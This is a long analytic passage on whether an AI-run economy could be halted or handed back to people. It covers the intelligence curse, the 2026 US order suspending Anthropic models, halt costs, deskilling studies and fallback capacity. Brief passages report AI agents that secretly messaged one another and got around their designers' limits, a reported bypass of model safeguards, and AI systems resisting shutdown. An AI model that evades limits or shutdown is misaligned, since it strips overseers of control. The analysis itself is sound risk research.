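Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and agreed with Haber and Menaldo about the years before the 1970s. But no country produced much oil before 1918, and for decades afterwards a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries, but after 1980 they did so at less than half the rate of other countries.

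Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo compared oil producers mainly with their own past. Oil producers became slightly more democratic, but countries without oil became much more democratic in the same years. Once Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, they found that oil held back democracy even with fixed effects. The effect was modest. An increase of about $2,600 in yearly oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 to 5 points out of 100 over five years, depending on the year they chose for the change.

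This timing supports the idea that it matters who receives the money. Oil did little harm to democracy until governments could fund themselves with it, though Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause. If the parallel holds, income from AI would let a government stop relying on its taxpayers only once it could collect that income. If AI companies kept most of it, as the oil companies once did, the government would still need other taxpayers, but the companies might become powerful enough to resist it.

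Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that there is a general resource curse. They think it is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even this evidence is biased because it comes from the small oil principalities that survived. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while they were major oil producers. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than others in the region.

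On balance, oil money since about 1980 has probably helped some dictatorships to last. There is much less reason to think it destroys democracies, and Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect on countries that are already democratic. The oil evidence also covers only rulers' dependence on taxes. A ruler who doesn't need taxes still needs soldiers, police and officials, and AI could remove that need too.

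### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI would affect governments and companies much as oil affects rentier states, only more severely. In their view, powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power. AI that replaces labour would remove the financial reason. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the government would gain nothing from paying for schools. Unlike oil, AI would also keep improving and never run out, so governments would have little reason to develop other sources of income.

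Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue as a warning sign. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich industrial country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI caused the share from company taxes to approach such levels elsewhere, they would take that as evidence that the curse had begun.

Oil states don't all treat their people alike. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 a year per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers who fear a revolt, as Oman's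 did, build a welfare state to prevent one.

Rulers who fear revolt also depend on their people, because they need them to stay peaceful. Drago and Laine doubt that this dependence would last, because AI could detect plots early and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. They point to the ancient shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and power became concentrated in that elite. Iron later allowed rulers to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could reverse that change if a few people controlled them.

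### What protects people whom production doesn't need

People can have political power even when the economy doesn't need their work. Most pensioners no longer work, yet they vote, and elected governments usually hesitate to cut their pensions. Norway is another example. It has an oil fund of over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and it remains a democracy whose people have benefited from the money.

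Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press long before it found oil. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. Institutions can evidently protect people for decades after a government gains another source of income. This is good evidence against the view that people would lose their political power as soon as they lost their jobs.

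But Norway gets about 70% of its government revenue from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still staff its army, hospitals and ministries. Pensioners live among people whose work the economy needs. Their working children can vote and strike on their behalf, and have a selfish reason to, because they expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners also have a claim based on the work they did and the contributions they paid. If the economy needed nobody's work, people would have no working relatives to strike for them, and later generations would have no past work on which to base a claim.

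Elections and laws would remain, but they work only if whoever commands the police and the army abides by them. A president who loses an election today and won't leave needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. A president with obedient machines would not need those people. But voters might be better protected by machines that reliably obeyed the courts than by human soldiers, who sometimes support coups. People's safety would then depend on how the machines were built and who could alter them, whether or not anyone still needed human labour.

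Governments might also keep supporting people because doing so had become cheap. If the economy were a hundred times larger, 1% of output would give everyone today's average income, although the money might buy less land and energy. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine reply that even a generous government could suffer in competition with other states. They draw on work by MacInnes and colleagues to argue that states can't freely choose how to organise themselves, because they have to keep up with their rivals.

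The strength of that pressure depends on how much it costs to support people. Suppose two states reinvest everything they produce and grow by 10% a year. If one of them instead spends 1% of its output on its people, it grows by 9.9%, and after a century its economy is about 9% smaller than its rival's. If it spends 20%, it grows by 8% and ends up 84% smaller. A government could probably accept the smaller gap, especially if it had allies, but the larger one might leave it unable to defend itself.

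## Whether an AI-run economy could be halted

People who can no longer put pressure on firms by striking might still be able to stop the AI systems. Halting an AI-run activity means stopping it on purpose, whether for an hour or for good, and it requires six things. Someone has to notice a problem. People with enough power have to agree to act, and they need the legal authority to do so. Their order has to reach whoever runs the AI systems, and the systems have to comply. Everyone then has to live through the stoppage. If each of these had an independent 90% chance of happening, the chance of all six happening would be only about 53%.

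### From noticing a problem to stopping the systems

The United States carried out a small halt in June 2026. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the government ordered it to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, another of its most advanced models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

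*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, relays reports that another US company warned senior officials about a way past the models' safeguards. Anyone who used it could get the models to search for unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. The fault was in particular products, and researchers could demonstrate it by trying the method.

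In an AI-run economy, trouble could also arise from interactions among many systems that each pass inspection. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, describes about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI research environment that found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages and got around some of the limits their designers had set. Fortunato objects that Europe's AI Act focuses mainly on single models, much as regulators focused on single banks before the financial crisis. People would notice trouble even later if they relied on reports written by AI systems.

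Officials who see a danger may take too long to agree on a response. They can save time by agreeing beforehand on a rule that halts activity automatically. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. China introduced one at the start of 2016 (BOFIT, *Weekly Review 1/2016*, 2016). It paused trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies moved by more than 5%, and closed the market for the day when the index moved by more than 7%. Falling prices closed the market twice in the first week. The second time, on 7 January, the trading day lasted 29 minutes, about half of which was the pause (Cendrowski, *China's Trading Day Only Lasted 29 Minutes*, 2016). The regulator dropped the rule that evening. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) calls it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's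 markets.

A spokesman for the regulator said the rule had done more harm than good. Fortune (2016) reported that analysts thought the two limits were too low and too close together. Anyone who still wanted to sell after the pause had a reason to hurry before the market closed, though not everyone agrees that sellers did. A rule that halted AI services at some level of danger could similarly make firms rush to finish work before the cut-off. The Chinese closures were also easy to bear, because factories and shops carried on and shareholders who can't sell one day can usually sell the next. Halting AI services could do more immediate harm if it cut off a hospital's electricity.

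Whoever orders a halt also needs the authority to do so. The Commerce Department based its June order on export law, and Mayer Brown finds several parts of the order unprecedented. The department treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. One customer sued to have the order set aside. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it at once, so the legal doubts didn't delay the halt. A company that refused and went to court might have kept its systems running for much longer, and an American order might not have bound a foreign company.

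The US government's order reached Anthropic in a single letter, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Anthropic couldn't identify them at short notice, so Americans lost access too. Two weeks later the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic said the approval covered US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. In an AI-run economy, officials would have to decide from the start which systems to exempt, because an order to stop every system would also stop the ones that pump water. They would also have to reach thousands of firms and anyone who ran a copy of an AI system on their own computers.

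Halting an AI-run economy requires the AI systems to stop when ordered and stay stopped. Nobody can yet guarantee this for systems much more capable than today's.

Losing Fable 5 caused its users little disruption. The public had had the model for only three days, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) points out. A government can evidently stop one company's newest products within hours. It is much harder to know whether a country could cope with losing the AI systems that ran its farms and factories.

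### What a stoppage would cost

A right to halt AI systems is of little use if halting them would cause more harm than people could bear, as it would if the food supply were so brittle that any change would cause a famine. How close an economy is to that point depends mainly on how much it relies on AI services and how easily people and other machines could replace them.

Economists can estimate the loss with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of the things that go into it. Set output, AI services and everything else (people, land and other equipment) at 1 before the halt. Then:

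output = [*a* × AI^((*s* − 1)/*s*) + (1 − *a*) × rest^((*s* − 1)/*s*)]^(*s*/(*s* − 1))

Here *a* is the share of national income that goes to AI services before the halt, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution. If AI services became 1% more expensive relative to everything else, firms would use about *s*% less of them relative to everything else. As *s* approaches zero, nothing can replace AI services, so halving them halves output, however small *a* is.

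Suppose a halt removes half of all AI services when *a* is 5% and *s* is 0.5. The exponent (*s* − 1)/*s* is then −1, and 0.5 to the power of −1 is 2, so output is 1/(0.05 × 2 + 0.95), or 0.952, a loss of about 5%. The table gives the loss for other values of *a* and *s*, and for a halt that removes nine-tenths of AI services.

| AI's share of income (*a*) | Ease of substitution (*s*) | Output lost if half of AI services stop | Output lost if nine-tenths stop |
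|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 5% | 31% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 13% | 79% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 23% | 73% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 35% | 86% |

AI's share of income matters much more in a shallow halt than in a deep one. When *s* is 0.2, an economy that pays only 5% of its income for AI services still loses 79% of its output if nine-tenths of them stop. Firms can pay little for something they can't do without. For a complete halt, the formula gives zero output whenever *s* is 1 or less, which overstates the loss because people can do some things without AI.

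Nobody has measured *s* for AI services in an AI-run economy. The *Appendix to “What if?”* (2022), which accompanies a forecast for the German economy, cites a survey of estimates for energy. The estimates for periods of less than a year average 0.18 for natural gas and 0.02 for heating oil. If AI services were as hard to replace as gas, the rows with 0.2 would be more realistic.

If AI did nearly everything in an economy, halting it would sharply cut output even if people could easily replace it. In Restrepo's long-run model, people and compute can replace each other. If the labour share is 1%, removing half the compute cuts output by 49.5%, and removing all of it cuts output by 99%. In the earlier illustration, people would be left with $100 trillion a year, which is close to what the world produces now. They might be no poorer than people are today, provided they still had the skills and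 equipment to do the work. But they would have to make the transition from an economy a hundred times larger, and there might be more people to feed than there are now.

The value of *s* also depends on how much notice people get. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) gives the example of a glass-melting furnace. Switching it from gas to oil overnight is probably impossible, but German industry has done it when given time. A halt that a government announces a year ahead should therefore cost less than a sudden one, though an emergency may leave no time for an announcement. But the second week of a sudden stoppage could be worse than the first, because shops can initially sell what is on their shelves and hospitals can use the medicines in their cupboards.

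### How the method did when Germany lost Russian gas

In March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) used this kind of formula in *What if?* to estimate what would happen if Germany lost its Russian gas, which had made up 55% of its supply in 2020. They assumed that other countries could replace a little of it and that power stations could burn coal instead, which would leave households, factories and offices with 30% less gas.

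Gas made up only about 1% of Germany's national expenditure. Bachmann and colleagues chose a cautious *s* of 0.1, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.3%. With no substitution, it gives 30%. They also used a much more detailed model of trade between industries and countries, which gave a loss below 1%. They forecast a fall in GDP of between 0.5% and 3%. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%, and the head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cut-off could bring the worst crisis since the Second World War.

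Russia began to cut gas supplies in June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. Moll and Schularick had both worked on the forecast, so their later review of it with Zachmann was partly an assessment of their own work. The three found that Germany used about 20% less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in earlier years. GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but industry as a whole barely shrank, partly because firms could import gas-intensive products such as ammonia instead of making them. Many managers had said that their plants couldn't replace gas, which may have been true of those plants but not of the country as a whole.

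Tom Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, disputes this optimistic account. *The Energy Crisis in Germany* (Krebs 2023) compares the economy's performance with the strong growth that forecasters had expected before the invasion. A year into the crisis, output was 4.3% below those forecasts and real wages were 3.4% below. The same method gives an output loss of 2.5% for the pandemic in 2020. Krebs adds that Germany avoided a gas shortage partly by luck.

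A loss of 4.3% is more than Bachmann and colleagues predicted, but it includes all of the war's effects on the German economy, such as higher oil prices and greater uncertainty. It is also far below the 20% loss that the formula gives for the actual fall in gas use if nothing can replace gas. The method got the rough size of the loss right, and a formula with two inputs can be expected to do little more than that.

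An AI halt could still be much harder to bear. Germany lost a fifth of its gas, a fuel that made up 1% of its spending, and other countries sold it more. If every country halted its AI services at once, none could import them. Germany also had managers and engineers to plan how to adapt, and Moll and colleagues collected 36 examples of what firms and households did. In an AI-run economy, a halt might stop the systems that would do this planning.

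### Lockdowns and a ban on ChatGPT

Governments deliberately stopped whole industries in 2020. In Germany, the pandemic almost completely shut down air transport, hospitality and entertainment, according to the *Appendix to “What if?”*. These industries had about 2.65 million employees, nearly 6% of the country's total, and produced about 3% of its output. German GDP fell by 4.5% that year, partly because of the lockdowns, but also because people stayed at home out of caution and foreign customers bought less.

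The Covid-19 lockdowns are good evidence that a democracy can close part of its economy for months if people can see the danger. But officials closed restaurants and theatres, which people could do without for a while, and kept farms, hospitals and power stations open. They could do the same in an AI-run economy only if they knew which AI systems did essential work and could leave those running. If one model both took restaurant bookings and scheduled hospital operations, officials might be unable to stop one activity without stopping the other.

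The best-studied case of people suddenly losing an AI tool is Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority blocked it over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban about four weeks later. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) measured the effect by following more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The chance that an Italian programmer would publish a new software version fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. The study's broader measures of activity didn't change significantly.

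Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on over 36,000 programmers. It found that the ban had no consistent effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they got slightly less routine work done. Less experienced programmers did more without ChatGPT, possibly because they had been losing time to wrong answers they couldn't recognise. They were about 10% more likely to record some output on the first two working days of the ban.

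A few days may be too short to judge by, since software takes weeks to plan, write and test. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over about four months, including the whole ban. Losing ChatGPT lowered Italian programmers' output by 6.4% and their uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. The ban also affected financial analysts. Those in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, according to *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues).

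All these figures measure the loss of one product less than five months old. Italians could still use rival chatbots and GitHub's own coding assistant, and many got around the ban with software that hid their location. A halt of all AI services after decades of use would probably cost far more than 6.4%. A halt in a single country could also be hard to enforce, since people who want to keep using a service will look for it abroad.

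### Why rivals would keep their systems running

A halt can benefit everyone, but whoever stops bears most of the cost. Suppose two countries each run AI systems that add 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and that the disaster would cost each country two years' output. Either country could remove the risk it adds by halving its AI services for a year, at a cost of 13% of a year's output. This would spare each country an expected loss of 10% of a year's output (5% of two years). A country that cut back alone would lose more than it gained, so neither has a reason to go first. If both cut back, each would give up 13% and avoid an expected loss of 20%.

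The problem gets worse as more countries are involved. If ten countries each added 1 percentage point to the danger, a country that stopped alone would avoid an expected loss of only 2%. Stopping is easier when countries fear a worse disaster. If the disaster would cost three years' output, each of the two countries would avoid an expected loss of 15% by stopping alone, so both would stop without any agreement. Governments locked down in 2020 without waiting for a treaty partly because much of the benefit went to their own citizens.

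Competition makes it harder to stop alone. Fortunato observes that companies may sincerely want safe AI but are at a disadvantage if they slow down, and that governments fear holding back firms they regard as strategic assets. The June 2026 order stopped two models from one company, whose customers could turn to its rivals. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's reply that applying the same standard to every leading developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If a government halted all its firms, business would go abroad.

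Countries that rely on foreign AI have even less choice. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026, foreign customers, including many of Europe's largest companies, lost access to AI models because of a dispute between the US government and an American company. The customers had no part in the decision. Their own governments could not have halted the same models worldwide, because they could only cut off users in their own countries.

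An agreement to stop together would require each side to trust or verify that the others had stopped. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) suggests why that trust may be lacking. Each owner of an automated organisation would like the others to shut down their AI systems first, so that it could take their business before shutting down its own. If all the owners reason this way, nobody stops, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stop.

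### If every AI system accepted being shut down

GideonF's essay assumes that developers know how to build AI systems, even very powerful ones, that shut down when asked, don't try to prevent shutdown and broadly do what their operators want. Some developers might still build systems that resist shutdown or control. But GideonF argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the direction of civilisation even without such systems, and describes several ways this could happen.

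Only a few people might have access to the off switches, such as the board of an automated company or a dictator who no longer needed soldiers or workers. They might also give up the switches, either because they came to believe that shutting down an AI system was like killing someone or because they feared that hackers or fellow directors would use the switches against them. A legislature could give AI systems a legal right to keep running and put it in a part of the constitution that nobody may amend. AI systems that produced most books, news and entertainment could also influence what people want, so that few people ever wished to halt the AI-run economy.

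An AI-run economy could also go unhalted even if the shutdown mechanism works and neither people's beliefs nor the law have changed. If a halt would be catastrophic, the people in charge won't order one, and those who profit from the systems will lobby to keep it that way. If organisations that never overrule their AI systems outcompete those that sometimes do, most of the survivors will be organisations that never do. Their owners may then keep a formal veto that they can't use without losing to competitors.

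David Manheim, commenting on the essay, objected that a majority of citizens in a democracy already can't reliably make a company turn off a data centre, and certainly can't do it quickly, because laws protect the company. If people already lack this power, AI can't take it from them. The objection applies to much of the literature on disempowerment. Manheim is right about the present, but majorities fail today mostly because of legal protections and powerful opponents, and with enough time and support they can change the law. If the economy had come to depend on AI for food and electricity, changing the law would not remove the harm a halt would cause.

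Heavy use of AI doesn't have to make an economy impossible to halt. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate work to AI may keep real decision rights, replacements for the AI systems and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Competition is likely to make firms give up the replacements first. A firm that keeps spare staff and equipment pays for them every year and may never need them, while a rival that relies entirely on AI can charge less.

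## Whether work could be returned to people

Competition pushes firms to give up the spare staff and equipment that people would need after a halt. Reversing an AI-run activity means returning it to people or to an earlier arrangement. This is harder than halting it, because something has to take the AI system's place. A city could take just a minute to switch off the AI system that runs its waterworks, but it would then need people who knew how much chlorine to add and could open the valves without the software.

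### What people would need in order to take over

Fallback capacity consists of the skills, staff, tools and records people need to carry on without the AI systems, and the legal right to use these resources. Each part decays differently when nobody uses it.

| What people need | At the waterworks | How it decays |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Operators who can run the plant through a storm | They forget, change jobs and retire |
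| Usable tools | Control panels and hand-operated valves | Valves seize up, and new pumps come without controls for people |
| Readable records | Pipe maps and dosing instructions | The plant changes and the documents don't, or only software can read them |
| Legal powers | Operating licences and a contract the city can end | Licences lapse, and officials sign longer contracts |
| Spare equipment | Older pumps and a store of parts | Managers sell it, and manufacturers stop making parts |

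A staff list can make this capacity look better than it is. Suppose the city has 200 operators, spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, and stops hiring on the day the AI system takes over. Five retire each year, so 150 are left after ten years, but none of them has run the plant in that time. They could also do little if the valves no longer had handles. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) lists lost skills and the cost of removing embedded AI systems among the reasons people might never regain control once they had lost it.

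### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a dilemma that applies to most new technologies. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Cities have since grown up around the car, and the pollution is now obvious to everyone.

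Collingridge called this second stage entrenchment. Other technologies adapt to the established one, so changing it means changing them too. If the waterworks' suppliers, repair crews and billing office all dealt with its AI system through automated messages, the city would have to change their systems as well as its own.

He thought better forecasting would not solve the problem, and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Such decisions meet four criteria:

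- People can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply.
- The mistake does little damage in the meantime.
- Correcting it is quick and cheap.
- Other options stay open.

Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost, because people lose less by abandoning them. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he also distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. A country with ten waterworks could follow his advice by handing one to an AI system on a short contract and waiting to see how it handled a drought and a flood. A single AI system for all ten might be cheaper to run but would be much harder to replace.

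Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that people who can't predict its harms can't know how much to spend on this, because the mistakes might turn out to be rare or trivial. He recommends only that some of the options under development be easy to correct.

A rough estimate of the danger is often enough, which weakens the objection. Suppose a city spends $2 million a year to keep crews who could take over the waterworks and prevent $100 million of damage if the AI system failed. The crews are worth the money if the chance of failure is above 2% a year. The city doesn't need a precise forecast to judge whether it is above 2%. But if a private company ran the waterworks and would bear only $20 million of the damage, it would keep the crews only if the chance were above 10%. Firms will therefore tend to keep less fallback capacity than the public needs, even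 when they judge the danger correctly.

### How quickly people lose skills

Doctors provide the best-known evidence that people lose skills when AI helps them. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for bowel growths such as adenomas, which can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those they performed without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The margin of error runs from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a fall of 10.5. The study did not assign procedures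 to the two periods at random, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial didn't find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The trial counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

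| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors, the only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. The trial can't rule out a modest loss. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' final rate could be between roughly 23% and 31%.

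The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. If so, the Polish result is the better guide to the first days after an AI system fails, and the Norwegian result is the better guide to the months after people take the work back. But the experienced Norwegians had gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may never have relied on it much.

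People can also fail to acquire a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check an AI system's work.

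Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the average of the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better scorers may simply have been more eager to learn.

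Larger studies show a similar pattern. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement, except among users on the rosters of two elite contests. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. People also asked more often when help cost them less.

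None of this shows that whole industries are losing their skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that it supports no claim about the whole population in either direction. The experiments that test people without AI involve about a thousand participants at most. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these don't show what users could later do alone.

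Short studies of single tasks also leave out most of what preserves a skill in an industry. A hospital can cope if some of its doctors get worse, as long as others can correct them. But an industry can lose a skill that no individual has forgotten, because the people who have it retire and nobody replaces them. A quiz given an hour after a lesson can't detect this. Shen and Tamkin also expect people to learn even less when AI agents do the work unprompted, because their participants at least had to think about what to ask.

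### Why people might stop training before any job disappears

People decide whether to train for a job years before they do it, so if they expect automation, the supply of skilled workers can fall while every job still exists. Suppose training as a waterworks operator takes four years and costs a recruit $30,000 a year in lost earnings, or $120,000 in all. The job then pays $15,000 a year more than the alternative for 30 years, a total of $450,000. If the recruit expects a 5% chance each year, starting now, that AI will take over the job, the extra pay is worth about $182,000 on average, ignoring interest. At 10%, it is worth about $85,000, which is less than the cost of training, so a sensible recruit would do something else.

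Such fears can come true even if they are mistaken, because of the shortage of skilled people that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Employers, too, have little reason to pay for training in a job they expect to abolish.

Automation can also disrupt training by taking over beginners' tasks. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which experts have tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down. Novices acquire it by working beside an expert. Because they have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't yet have, they pay for this training by doing the expert's routine work for low wages. When machines take over the routine work, novices have less to offer, and the best experts take on fewer of them.

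In Ide's model, output rises as soon as firms automate, but growth can slow later, even if as many novices have jobs as before, because some of them learn from worse experts and become worse teachers themselves. The opposite can happen if automation saves experts enough supervision time to run larger operations and take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, because young workers have done relatively badly in the occupations most exposed to it. The model covers automation that has already arrived, so the claim that people avoid training because they expect automation still rests mainly on reasoning like the recruit's.

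### Bringing back a warhead material and the sextant

The US government has had to recover a manufacturing process that it had let lapse. Around 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, decided to make more Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 warhead that it had last made in the 1980s. The agency had kept few records, and almost all the expert staff had retired or left, according to a passage Fox News quotes from the GAO, Congress's audit office. Staff reconstructed the process from old documents and had to build a new plant, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the agency spent $69 million on production problems and finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

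Even perfect records might not have been enough. According to the Los Alamos laboratory's account of the recovery, the old process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient. The original workers hadn't known it mattered, and modern purification removed it.

Critics of the nuclear programme dispute that lost expertise caused the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames bad management, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico argues that the agency only had to give the work some priority. The GAO report partly supports them. The agency knew it lacked the knowledge and had a plan for this, but it opened the new plant about a year late and didn't use its pilot plant as intended. Bad management probably explains the missed deadline, but the agency would have had much less to manage if it had kept the process going.

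The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation and later restored it as a backup. Sailors using this method work out a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun and stars with a sextant. The Navy had dropped it by 2006, because satellite navigation was far more accurate and officers had to learn a complicated electronic system. "We don't have infinite training time available," the admiral in charge of training told Michigan Public (2016). The Navy began teaching celestial navigation again to ships' navigators in 2011 and to Naval Academy students in 2015. By then the Navy was worried about cyberattacks, and an academy instructor told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that satellite navigation had "no backup".

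Restoring celestial navigation training took little effort, but the training is shallow. The Naval Academy's course includes three hours on the subject, according to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), although nearly 600 students a year also get some practice at sea. The Navy's school for ship's officers gives it 26 hours, Ocean Navigator reports. One person interviewed in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* thought that learning to use a sextant in the field could take a whole year of classes. Requiring proficiency doesn't guarantee practice either. The Coast Guard requires it on its largest ships, but most sextants get more attention during annual inventories than from officers on watch, according to a critical article from the U.S. Naval Institute.

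The Navy had a much easier task than the warhead agency because textbooks and sextants were still on sale and sailors elsewhere had never stopped navigating by the stars. The method for making Fogbank was secret, so nobody outside the government could have preserved it. A firm whose AI system ran its plant by confidential methods would be in a similar position to the warhead agency, unless it kept records that people could follow.

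### Whether AI could teach the lost skills

If people lost a skill, AI systems might be able to teach it to them. An AI system that ran a waterworks could log every decision and write the manual, leaving far better records than the makers of Fogbank did. It could also let recruits practise on a simulated plant.

AI can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and let a randomly chosen group use AI. On a test without AI, that group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the group was still 5.1 points ahead. Students who had used AI to explain ideas kept their gains, but those who had used it to draft their essays wrote no better without it than students who had not been allowed to use AI.

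The design of the tutor matters too. Fan describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand school students. An ordinary chatbot improved their mathematics practice work by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice work by 127% and did not detectably harm exam scores.

AI tutors would help most where human teachers are scarce. Suppose that only ten people still know how to run a waterworks, the country needs 1,000, and each person who knows the job can train four others in two years. There would be 50 trained people after two years, 250 after four, and 1,250 after six. With enough good AI tutors, everyone needed could train at once and finish in two years, but people would still need water during those two years.

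The AI tutor may also be unavailable when people need it. If they are taking the work back because they no longer trust the AI system, they can't safely rely on its lessons, and a general halt to AI systems would stop the other tutors too. People would therefore have to learn beforehand and practise on real equipment.

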